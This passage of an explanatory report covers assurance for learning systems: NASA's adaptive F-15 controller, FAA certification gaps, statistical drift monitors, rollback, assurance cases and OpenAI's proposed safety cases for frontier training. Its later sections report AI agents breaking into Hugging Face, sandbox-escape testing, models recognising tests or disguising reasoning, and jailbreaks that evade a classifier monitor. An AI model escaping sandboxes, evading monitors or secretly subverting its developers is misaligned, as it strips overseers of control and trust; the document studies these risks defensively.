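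The pilots were learning too. Without the network, Pilot A gave the task of moving into position a rating of 6 on his first flight with the stabilator stuck at its normal position, and a 3 with the same failure on a later day. With the network on, he also gave it a 3. The project aimed to improve handling by one full level on the standard three-level scale, and the network met that target compared with his first flight but brought no improvement over the later one. The pilots had also begun, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll. This made pitch and roll errors occur together and may have changed what the network learned.

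### Where software assurance falls short

In a 2016 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (TC-16/4), Wilkinson and colleagues asked whether the existing standards for civil aircraft software, DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, could cover a controller that learns in flight. Their example controller updates its own parameters but applies the new values only after a trigger, such as a pilot's command or a detected fault.

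Such a controller is deterministic, since it behaves identically if it starts with the same learned values and receives the same inputs. But the researchers identified several parts of the standards that engineers would struggle to satisfy:

- Tests cannot cover every version, because a parameter that varies over a range can take infinitely many values. The right result of a test also varies with the system's learning history.
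- The standards require engineers to measure how much of the program their tests exercise. Tests could run every line of code and still try only a few of the possible learned states.
- Worst-case computing time and memory are harder to establish. A network that adds nodes as it learns, as the first F-15 network could, might grow too large to finish its calculations in time.
- Engineers must show that the code preserves every requirement on the system. Reviewing code line by line is a poor way to check stability, which depends on how the whole controller and aircraft behave together.

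Other parts, such as following coding standards, might be no harder than usual. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that software assurance alone could not make an adaptive system safe. Engineers would first have to set safety requirements for the whole system and build an argument that it meets them. They could then check the software against those requirements, relying more on mathematical analysis and simulation and less on testing. The report proposes five system-level requirements:

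| Requirement | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Learning is stable and converges | Proof during development, with explicit assumptions and limits |
| Learning remains stable and convergent in operation | Limits on inputs and learned values; monitors with a planned recovery from each alarm |
| The learner controls the aircraft only when appropriate | Health monitoring and confidence measures to switch it on and off |
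| Switching the learner on or off is safe | Gradual transfer of control; learning before the learner takes over |
| The learner does not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution | Dead zones; updates only when the data are informative |

The F-15 tests show that this list is incomplete. The dead zones helped meet the fifth requirement, but they also stopped the network from correcting the oscillation. Engineers would need a sixth requirement, that the system learns when the pilot needs it to, and a test in which errors are small but harmful.

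Some designs also make it harder to recover from an alarm. If a system learns a parameter, such as an estimate of the aircraft's behaviour, engineers can set a safe range for it and return to a fixed value when the learned value leaves that range. They must still show that the sudden jump to the fixed value is safe. When a network adjusts the control commands directly, as in the second F-15 controller, Wilkinson and colleagues warn that there may be no safe range to set and no adequate controller to return to. Safety may then depend entirely on proof completed before the system enters service.

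The NASA pilots could get back a healthy aircraft by disengaging the research system, because only software was holding the stabilator still. After real damage, the fallback would be a conventional controller that might already be performing poorly.

Wilkinson and colleagues argued that regulators could adopt their approach without major changes to the rules, but acknowledged that two techniques it needed did not yet exist. One would divide the learned states into a manageable number of groups, so that engineers could check each group instead of every state. The other would measure how much of the full range those checks had covered. They recommended trying the approach on a real adaptive system, so their report is better evidence of what certification would require than of whether anyone could achieve it.

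### From research aircraft to certified aircraft

NASA later developed and evaluated an improved version of the second controller. A NASA account describes the F-15 as a test aircraft for continuing research into adaptive control, not as a step towards certifying a particular product. NASA also used a small unmanned model of a commercial aircraft to study L1 adaptive control, which is designed to let a controller adapt quickly without becoming less stable.

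By April 2016, Boeing was using adaptive control in production of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb. But Wilkinson and colleagues stated in their report that month that no commercial aircraft had used controllers of the types they reviewed. Any later approval would depend on current aviation policy for learning systems.

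## Detecting harmful change in use and reverting

The monitors for NASA's F-15 tracked how a network was learning. In many other systems, the right answers eventually become known, so the operator can count mistakes directly and compare them with the learning tolerance. Counting mistakes reveals harm from learning and from drift after release, which no approval test can detect.

### An alarm rule with a tolerance

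Not every change in the data does harm. A hospital may start to see younger patients, and its classifier may read their X-rays just as well. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore propose an alarm that responds only to a rise in risk. Risk here means the average of some loss, such as 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. The operator needs two bounds:

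- U₀, an upper confidence bound on the risk at approval, calculated once from a labelled sample;
- L_t, a lower confidence bound on the average risk over the first t cases in use, recalculated as results arrive.

The operator raises the alarm as soon as

L_t > U₀ + ε

where ε is the tolerated rise in risk.

A false alarm can happen only if one of the bounds is wrong. Suppose the risk has risen by no more than ε and both bounds hold. Then L_t is at most the current risk, the current risk is at most the original risk plus ε, and that sum is at most U₀ + ε, so there is no alarm. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The proof requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, but the mix of cases may change in any way.

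Suppose the pneumonia classifier missed 80 of 1,000 patients with pneumonia at approval, or 8%. The upper bound on its miss rate, with 97.5% confidence, is about 10%. Adding a tolerance of two points to that bound puts the alarm threshold at 12%. But two points above the measured 8% is only 10%, so a true miss rate of 11% would exceed the tolerance and probably never raise an alarm. With 10,000 patients in the approval sample, the threshold would fall to about 10.5%.

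The same rule works with a fixed limit, like the floors in a learning tolerance, or with a limit on the relative increase in risk. Because U₀ comes from the approved version, the threshold stays fixed even as small changes to the system accumulate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the rule, with a tolerance of 10%, on handwritten digits that they had blurred, shifted sideways or covered with zigzag lines. Only the sideways shift consistently harmed the network, although it would arguably trouble a human reader least. In colour photographs with three levels of added fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. An operator judging these changes by eye could easily have worried about the wrong ones.

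### Why repeated ordinary tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test controls the false-alarm rate for a single look at the data. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test, just as the chance of a mistake grows over a series of approvals. An operator who tests each week's cases separately at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the classifier never gets worse. If the operator instead pools all the cases since the start, successive tests share data and the chance grows more slowly. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is about 19% after ten evenly spaced looks and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks keeps increasing.

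Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with up to 1,000 simulated results and lower bounds that were supposed to fail 10% of the time. The ordinary bound failed at that rate when they checked it once, but when they kept checking as results arrived, the share of runs in which it had failed soon passed 10%. A bound based on betting, the idea behind *PACE*, stayed within 10% because it remains valid however often it is checked.

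An operator could instead divide the permitted error among the looks, as continual validation does among updates. This also controls false alarms, but it does not account for the overlap between tests, so in the same simulations it gave looser bounds, which delay alarms.

### How long detection takes

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, derive an approximate formula for the number of cases before an alarm:

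τ = ln(1/δ) / (λΔ − ψ(λ)v), with ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ

Δ is how far the true risk lies above the alarm threshold, v is the variance of a single result, δ is the chance that the lower bound fails, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that determines which size of loss the monitor detects fastest. The table applies the formula to the classifier, with a threshold of 12%, a δ of 2.5% and 100 confirmed cases of pneumonia a month. It uses the best λ for each row, so a monitor that must detect losses of any size would be somewhat slower.

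| True miss rate | Confirmed cases before an alarm | Time | Extra missed cases, compared with a miss rate of 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2,460 | 25 months | 148 |
| 20% | 244 | 2½ months | 29 |
| 32% | 63 | 19 days | 15 |

The smallest loss does about ten times as much harm before the alarm as the largest. It would also still be undetected when the classifier's 12-month approval ends. The lower threshold that comes with the 10,000-patient approval sample would cut the longest wait for an alarm from 2,460 cases to fewer than 900, so money spent on testing before release also speeds up detection afterwards.

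These figures assume that the fault was present from the first monitored case. A fault that starts later takes longer to detect, because L_t refers to the average since monitoring began. If the classifier works normally for 1,000 cases of pneumonia and its miss rate then jumps to 32%, the average miss rate takes another 200 cases to reach 12%.

The operator can avoid this by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any test does. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this option, which has a weaker guarantee. A false alarm will eventually happen, but only after an average of at least 1/δ cases. With δ at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives about 160 cases to detect a miss rate of 32%, however long the classifier had been working normally.

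### When labels are late or missing

Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule still works if the true labels arrive in delayed batches, as confirmed diagnoses often do, but the alarm is delayed by the same amount. The labelled cases must also be a fair sample. Missed cases may go unrecorded among patients the classifier did not flag, so the hospital could choose some of these patients at random for further tests.

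Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by using a second model's predictions as provisional labels. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the second model on 6% of 10,000 X-rays. On another 200, which doctors have diagnosed, the classifier disagrees with the second model on 5% and with the doctors on 9%. The operator adds the four-point difference to the 6% and estimates an error rate of 10%. This estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the second model is, although an inaccurate one may not speed up detection.

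In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to small photographs. At each step, the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the labelled images raised it at about step 800. When the researchers gave a language model harder questions, the true risk passed the limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the labelled-only monitor at about step 530. Better second models gave earlier alarms. The improvement is modest, and the experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, which would be too high for most hospitals.

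Zhang and colleagues also tested a method by Schirmer and colleagues that uses no labels from the period of use. It replaces true mistakes with a stand-in, such as low confidence. The method had not raised an alarm by the end of the experiment with photographs. Its guarantee holds only if the stand-in does not flag correct answers as mistakes much more often in use than it did at approval, and checking this would require labels from the period of use.

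### Conformal monitoring

Conformal monitoring checks whether new cases still resemble old ones. For each new case, the software calculates a score, such as the classifier's confidence, and finds its rank among earlier scores. If nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The software bets imaginary money against an even spread, by the same rules as the *PACE* test, and raises an alarm if the money ever grows twentyfold. This again limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

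In the usual version, each new score joins the group used for later comparisons, so after a shift the altered cases gradually come to count as normal. When Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this version, it consistently detected only abrupt changes, and a slow harmful drift produced much the same result as a slow harmless one. If the shift was present from the first case, the method had no normal cases for comparison and missed it.

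Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, follow Shaer and colleagues in comparing every new score with a fixed reference set. Each bet carries a charge because that set is limited in size. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, the average rank has to move more than 0.043 from 0.5 before betting can be profitable. The charge also uses up money while nothing is wrong. A tester who always bet a tenth of the maximum would on average have less than a thousandth of the money left after 1,000 normal cases, and would have to win back the rest after a shift.

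With Shaer and colleagues' method, the typical delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases. The new method divides the starting money into portions that enter the betting at different times, so some is always left when a late shift comes. On simulated data and corrupted photographs, it detected shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases two to five times faster than earlier conformal methods. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the normal period's length, and the researchers prove that no method with the same control of false alarms can avoid this.

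Monitoring inputs alone cannot show whether a change does harm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses labels to distinguish three situations, illustrated with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the monitor reweights its reference cases and raises no alarm. If they become much older than any in the training data, reweighting cannot account for the change, and the monitor raises an alarm. If a new microbe makes the illness more severe in children, predictions fail although the patients look the same as before, which suggests that the disease has changed. The method behaved as intended in simulations of all three situations. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory by adding a missing assumption.

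All these guarantees can fail when the monitored system is learning. Conformal methods usually assume that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines forecasting models that adapt during use, where successive scores can depend on one another and adaptation can strengthen the dependence. An alarm may then be caused by the learning process rather than by a change outside the system. With periodic retraining, the operator can start a new monitor for each frozen version, but this isn't possible with an online learner because it has no frozen versions.

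Deliberate attacks can also evade detection. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a monitor for classifiers that screen out dangerous requests to language models. The monitor compares a classifier's recent scores with earlier ones. It detected 86.8% of shifts in a large set of controlled trials, after 40 steps on average. It also detected 17 of 20 simulated arrivals of real jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards. But when the researchers used attacks that had fooled the classifier, the monitor missed 38 of 40. The sample contained only 22 such attacks, but the result is plausible because a successful attack gets a score like that of a harmless request.

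### Choosing a response

An operator with no plan for responding to an alarm may lose much of the time that a fast monitor saves. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviews several recent methods for detecting harm and finds that none connects its alarms to a response procedure.

Stopping the learning is the quickest response. It is safe if the current version is still acceptable and the danger is in what the system might learn next, for example from poisoned data. It does not undo what the system has already learned. If drift triggered the alarm, stopping may make things worse, because the system was adapting to the drift by learning.

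Restoring an earlier version removes learned damage, but only if the operator has saved everything that shaped the system's behaviour. An agent that gets its old weights back but keeps its new memory may repeat the fault. The earlier version also has to do better than its successor under current conditions, which the operator can check on recent cases before switching. The operator must withhold the data that caused the damage, or the restored version may learn the same thing again.

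A fallback can take over when no learned version is trustworthy. For the classifier, doctors could read every X-ray without its help, which is safe only if there are enough doctors and they have kept up the skill. For a machine in motion, such as a damaged F-15, engineers must have verified both the fallback and the switch to it under the conditions in which the switch happens, not just in normal operation.

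These options work best together. A hospital could stop the learning at once, have doctors read the X-rays while it compares the stored versions on recent cases, and then restore the best version that meets every limit.

### A prototype from the US Navy

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that combines monitoring, retraining and replacement. The team works at a US naval aviation centre and wants software that tracks aircraft on ships' decks.

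Several small neural networks classify each image. For each network, the software calculates trust scores based on factors such as the gap between its two most likely answers and whether the most similar training images support its answer. A manager program weighs the networks' answers by these scores. A monitor checks the scores against requirements and uses a stored test set to detect forgetting. If the monitor finds a problem, it can notify people, start retraining or shut the system down.

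Each network has two sets of weights, a reserved set and an active set that keeps learning. The active set replaces the reserved one only if:

1. a human supervisor approves, unless the operator has switched this requirement off;
2. the new weights meet the safety and performance standards;
3. the current weights fail those standards, or the new ones perform better and the operator has allowed replacement for that reason.

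If both sets fail the standards, the software replaces nothing, and the system depends on the monitor to warn people or shut it down.

The researchers tested the design on images of rotated handwritten digits. A network trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees classified all the test images correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. To recognise unfamiliar images without labels, they trained a second kind of network to compress and reconstruct familiar ones. Its reconstruction errors grew as the digits were rotated further beyond the training range.

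The researchers then let the rotation increase over time. Retraining made little difference when the rotation changed quickly, but when it changed slowly, retraining with fast replacement of old data kept accuracy higher well beyond the original range. The monitor also warned of low confidence in the system that did not learn and in the one that replaced its data slowly. They ran each trial only three times. They give the speed as 10 degrees per step in the fast condition and 5 to 20 degrees in the slow one, so it is unclear how much the two differed.

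Since nobody labels the live images, the monitor uses confidence as a substitute for accuracy. The two were correlated in these trials, but the design also adds confidently labelled images to the training data, so training could reinforce confident mistakes. Two further components, which would predict future failures and certify the system for a period ahead, had not yet been tested experimentally.

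### When requirements change during operation

Somebody may change a requirement while a monitor is checking it. Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, study this problem in a network of sensors worn by a patient. After each request for data, a thermometer and then a pulse sensor must reply within two seconds. The monitor is a small state machine that moves to a new state at each reply and to an error state if time runs out.

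Suppose the thermometer has already replied when the staff add a glucose sensor. A replacement monitor would have no record of that reply and would wait for the next cycle, leaving the current cycle unchecked. Carwehl and colleagues instead edit the running monitor, adding a state for the glucose reply and keeping the monitor's current position. The edit waits in the same queue as the sensor readings, so it never interrupts a step. Changing a deadline can cause an immediate violation if the new limit has already passed.

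On a small Arduino computer, an edit took 1.01 milliseconds and a replacement took 5.11. The preserved record probably matters more than the four milliseconds saved. The monitors correctly classified all 180 test sequences, but the requirements stayed fixed in those tests. The study had no independent standard for judging results after a change and demonstrated only five changes, all to one requirement. A person still decides what each change should be.

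An operator can also keep using a statistical monitor after some changes to what it checks. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, L_t does not depend on the tolerance, so if the hospital tightens the tolerance from two points to one, the operator can compare the same L_t with the new threshold and lose no evidence. If the hospital changes what counts as a loss, such as by giving severe cases more weight, the operator has to recalculate both bounds from stored cases. If early results prompted the change, those results are no longer a fair test, and the operator should start again with new cases.

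### Rare and severe failures

A monitor that counts mistakes can raise an alarm only after some harm has occurred. This is tolerable when each mistake is minor or someone can correct it, but it is a serious weakness when failures are rare and severe.

Suppose a fatal error occurs in 1 of every 100,000 patients at approval and did not appear among the 1,000 patients in the approval sample. The upper bound on its rate is then about 0.37%. If learning makes the error a hundred times more common, its rate rises to 0.1%, which is still below that bound. The alarm would probably never sound, even with a tolerance of zero, although a hospital with 12,000 patients a year would see about 12 deaths a year from the error.

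The hospital could stop the system after the first death, but that would be too late for that patient. It could also monitor near misses, such as errors that a doctor caught in time. These are more common and give an earlier warning, but monitoring them works only if they have the same causes as deaths. A legal duty to monitor does not solve the problem either. If a failure must not happen even once, the protection has to come from proof, tests before release, or a fallback that takes over before the system can act.

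## Assurance arguments for a system that changes

Proofs, tests, monitors and fallbacks each deal with part of the risk, and whoever approves a learning system has to judge whether together they are enough. Engineers set out the reasoning for that judgement in an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

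### Claim, evidence and reasoning

An assurance case starts from a broad claim. In the US military framework of Kapusta and colleagues, the claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Engineers divide such a claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. This evidence can come from both tests and monitors, as Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) point out in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

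For the pneumonia classifier, a narrow claim might be that the version in service finds at least 90% of pneumonia cases in the three emergency departments. The evidence is that version 6 found 2,944 of 3,200 confirmed cases, or 92%. The reasoning that connects them is that the 3,200 cases are a fair sample of the departments' patients and that version 6 is the version in service.

When the maker releases version 7, the evidence is still true, because version 6 did find 2,944 cases, but it no longer supports the claim. An auditor who rereads the test report will find no mistake in it, so the assurance case has to record which version each result came from, including that version's prompts and stored memory.

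Kapusta and colleagues divide assurance into three phases: preparing for it, establishing it and maintaining it. They make any declaration of assurance depend on the maintenance phase. Repeating every test and inspection after every update would be slow and expensive, so it helps to know which parts of the argument depend on the version of the system.

### Toulmin's method

The validation framework that SERC published in 2022 can help find those parts. A team led by Bryan Mesmer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville treated validation as "argumentation, vs proof", in SERC's words, because it involves several stakeholders and environments that engineers only partly understand. The team diagrammed its arguments using a method from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Collopy, Sitterle and Petrillo (2020), in *Validation Testing of Autonomous Learning Systems*, had already applied Toulmin's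 method to systems that learn in the field. They consider these systems particularly hard to validate because the designer does not know which functions need proving.

In a Toulmin diagram, a warrant is the reason for thinking that a premise supports a conclusion. A warrant can also count against a conclusion or against another warrant. In SERC's Mars rover example, a fracture test supports the claim that the wheels can bear the expected loads. A simulation counts against the claim, but one expert argues that the simulation is unsuitable. Another expert disputes the inference from success on Earth to success on Mars.

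SERC sorts warrants into four types and gives critical questions that a sceptic can use to challenge each one. The table applies them to the classifier.

| Type of warrant | Invented example | A critical question |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A radiologist considers the test cases realistic | Is the expert's knowledge relevant to the claim? |
| Inspection | Version 6 found 92% of confirmed cases in a test | Does the test address the claim? |
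| Analysis | Version 7 is similar to version 6, so it will do as well | Are the two systems close enough? |
| Construction | The maker follows a procedure that rejects weak versions | Will the procedure produce the result in this setting? |

Anyone who uses an old test result to support a new version is relying on an analogy, as in the third row, perhaps without noticing. Writing the analogy down raises the question of whether the two versions are similar enough, which a count of negative flips could help answer. SERC believes that a handful of warrant types like these cover the arguments engineers use in validation, but leaves a full demonstration to later work.

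SERC also turns a diagram into probabilities. It calls a warrant apt if it is a relevant basis for drawing a conclusion in the case at hand. For example, the rule that all birds fly has exceptions such as penguins and injured birds. Someone who knows only that Ernie is a bird might put the probability that the rule is apt at 0.8. If a is the probability that a warrant is apt, then

P(claim) = a × P(claim | warrant apt) + (1 − a) × P(claim | warrant not apt)

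With several warrants, the calculation adds up every combination of apt and not apt. Conflicting evidence therefore leads to an intermediate degree of belief, and nobody has to decide which side is right.

### The value of one more test

SERC illustrates the calculation with a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners. A six-spoke wheel will certainly hold and costs $100,000 over the production run. A three-spoke wheel costs $40,000 but might break. SERC values wheels that hold at $100,000, so the six-spoke design has a net value of zero, and the three-spoke design has a net value of 100,000p − 40,000, where p is the probability that it holds.

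A simulation suggests that the three-spoke wheel will probably break, but an expert distrusts the simulation. SERC puts the probability that the simulation is apt at 0.28. If it is apt, the wheel has a 0.4 chance of holding. If not, the engineer falls back on a prior estimate of 0.1. Then

p = 0.28 × 0.4 + 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.184

and the three-spoke design has a net value of −$21,600, so the company should choose six spokes. One of the stated inputs doesn't match this result. With the figure of 0.4 that SERC gives for the simulation's aptness when the expert is right, the 0.28 would be 0.44. To get 0.28, that figure has to be 0.2. The company would choose six spokes either way.

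SERC considers whether the company should pay for a physical test of the three-spoke wheel before deciding. It assumes that the test will probably be apt and will probably favour the wheel. Including these expectations raises p to 0.688 and the net value to $28,800, and SERC concludes that the test is worth paying for if it costs no more than that.

This figure is too high, because planning a test cannot make a wheel stronger. A pass would raise p and a failure would lower it, but before the test the two possible values, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.184. Even a perfect test would be worth only $11,040, because it has a 0.184 chance of showing that the cheaper wheel holds, which would gain the company $60,000. Otherwise the company would buy the six-spoke wheel, as it would have done without the test.

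An imperfect test is worth less. If it passes 90% of sound designs and 10% of unsound ones, a pass raises p to 0.67, a failure lowers it to 0.02, and the test is worth about $6,700. If the engineers believed before testing that p was 0.688, they should already prefer three spokes, and a perfect test would add $12,480.

With this correction, the method could help the maker of a learning system decide whether collecting another month of confirmed cases is worth delaying an update. But SERC's examples are a rover and a vacuum cleaner's wheels, so they don't show how well the framework works for systems that learn.

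### Confidence that changes during operation

In a dynamic assurance case, software re-evaluates part of the argument while the system runs, using values from the monitors. *MoDALAS* is a framework for doing this in autonomous systems with learned components. Its software evaluates a goal model, a diagram that breaks the system's purpose into smaller goals, to determine whether a learned component is likely to meet those goals in current conditions. The system is meant to rely on the component only in conditions comparable to those in which engineers validated it. This guards against unfamiliar conditions, but it is not enough if the component keeps learning, because the engineers validated an earlier version.

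This example uses invented numbers to show how an update affects confidence in the classifier. Suppose the maker is 95% confident that version 6 misses 8% of pneumonia cases and thinks there is a 5% chance that it misses 14%. In the first month, the monitor records 14 misses among 100 confirmed cases. That result is nearly eight times as likely if the true rate is 14% as if it is 8%, so the odds in favour of 8% fall from 19 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, and confidence falls from 95% to 71%. A second month with the same result would reduce it to 25%. A real calculation would allow for more than two possible rates.

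Suppose version 6 has done well for long enough to raise confidence to 99.9%, and the maker replaces it with a version 7 that misses 14%. If the software carries the 99.9% over to version 7, two months with 14 misses each reduce confidence only to about 94%, so the old version's good record hides the new version's fault. To prevent this, the software has to start again at each release with a figure from the new version's own release test. For an online learner, the software would instead have to give older results less weight as learning continues.

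### Which claims survive an update

The maker can sort the claims in its argument by what each one refers to. A claim about the hospital or the test data can remain valid after an update, but a claim about the current version usually needs new evidence. The argument can also include claims about the update procedure, which covers versions that do not exist yet.

| Claim | What happens after an update |
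|---|---|
| Doctors diagnosed the test patients correctly | It survives, because it does not concern the classifier |
| Doctors can read every X-ray if the maker withdraws the classifier | It survives, but staffing may change for other reasons |
| The version in service has a sensitivity of at least 0.90 | It needs a new test |
| The monitor interprets the classifier's scores correctly | It needs a check, because the new version may use a different scale |
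| The maker can restore the reference version within 24 hours | It needs a new rehearsal if the update changed how the hospital stores records |
| The release test passes a version below the sensitivity floor at most 5% of the time | It concerns the procedure and survives while the test's assumptions hold |
| Training uses only diagnoses that a doctor has confirmed | It concerns the procedure, and the maker needs a record showing that each update complied |

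A claim about the procedure supports a conclusion about version 7 only if the maker can also show that version 7 went through the procedure and passed. Even then, the maker's confidence in version 7 should depend on how many candidates are bad, so a 5% error rate does not by itself justify 95% confidence. Suppose the test passes 90% of good versions and 5% of bad ones. If one in five candidates is bad, 1.4% of the released versions will be bad, but if nine in ten candidates are bad, a third of the released versions will be. The argument therefore needs either evidence about the quality of the candidates or a claim about the whole series of updates, such as the lifetime guarantee of continual validation. A proof about a certified region also covers later versions if the maker can show that their parameters are still inside it.

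For an online learner, evidence about a single version is soon out of date, and claims about the procedure have to carry more of the argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is an example. It concerns an AI system that developers train through debates to be honest and continue to train during deployment. The case has four main claims:

1. The system has become good at the debate game.
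2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become significantly less honest during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Tests at the end of training could support the first claim but not the third, which depends on the continuing training. The sketch also lists research problems that someone would have to solve before the argument became compelling.

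A record that a company followed its procedure is poor evidence of safety if the procedure doesn't cover the kind of failure that occurs, as OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o didn't cover sycophancy.

### Safety cases for training runs

Training poses the same problem, because the model changes at every step and the argument has to hold throughout the run. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new capabilities bring new complexity.

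The proposal followed incidents over the summer, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs.

The technical part of the proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the measures:

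- People and AI agents review the training data, and graders penalise models that exploit flaws in a task.
- Developers track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- Automated graders do not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so training does not teach the model to disguise it.
- Security teams attack the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
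- Tamper-proof storage keeps a record of what agents did.
- A monitor alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how people would review the case. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Internal overseers can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If someone finds a new flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect immediately.

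After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the root cause, and the company publishes its findings once the investigation ends. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* also mentions that senior managers' performance reviews would cover the safety case and incident response, and that developers would be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example to train or grade another model.

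Most of these measures concern the procedure, which suits a model that is still changing. But the attacks on the sandboxes show only that a particular checkpoint failed to escape. A later checkpoint may be better at escaping, so the security team has to repeat the attacks as training continues. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the model's later deployment.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases. A model also had to pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before wider release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a later OpenAI proposal that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure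 of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold, which is one reason OpenAI would combine the measure with other evaluations.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi judged that the September proposal would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Thezvi would also extend vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting blocked attempts would improve the evidence, because otherwise a model that tries to escape a hundred times and fails has the same record as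 one that never tries.

David Robinson, a safety lead who resigned from OpenAI, argued more broadly that current tests cannot guarantee safe behaviour after deployment and that AI companies need layers of safeguards like those in nuclear plants and busy airports. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his criticism, which was not a reply to the proposal.

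### The risk of confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they start from the conclusion that it is acceptable and look for evidence to support it. This invites confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The problem is worse for a learning system because the team reuses the argument at each update, and it is easier to put in new figures than to ask whether the argument still makes sense.

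SERC's wheel example shows that calculating a probability does not prevent expectations from being treated as evidence. Its authors expected the test to favour the wheel, and that expectation alone raised the probability from 0.184 to 0.688 before anyone ran the test.

One reply is to include evidence against the claim in the argument. SERC criticises Goal Structuring Notation, the format that most engineers use for such arguments, because it doesn't represent conflicting evidence or opinion. Toulmin diagrams do, and the critical questions, such as whether an expert giving an opinion is biased, prompt engineers to look for it. But a diagram may lack objections only because nobody looked for any.

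SERC also cites a method by Goodenough and colleagues that measures confidence in an argument by counting the defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, that engineers have eliminated. This rewards a team for looking for weaknesses, but the team also decides which defeaters to list. An argument looks strong if the team lists ten defeaters and eliminates nine, but it would look weak if the team had listed twenty and eliminated the same nine, even though the system would be the same.

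For OpenAI's dissent report, someone outside the training team looks for weaknesses. That person has less reason than the team to defend the run, but still works for the company that wants to finish it, so outside assessors are more independent. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for assessments it described as "complementing our safety cases". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

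Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it in the resulting models, that these models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts is weak evidence if nobody could have detected them.

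OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's published reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but they could not check it. An authority with the power to demand the evidence could check it and refuse permission, for instance under the evidence-based licences that Tate, Grier and colleagues examine in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*.

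## Rules that authorise changes in advance

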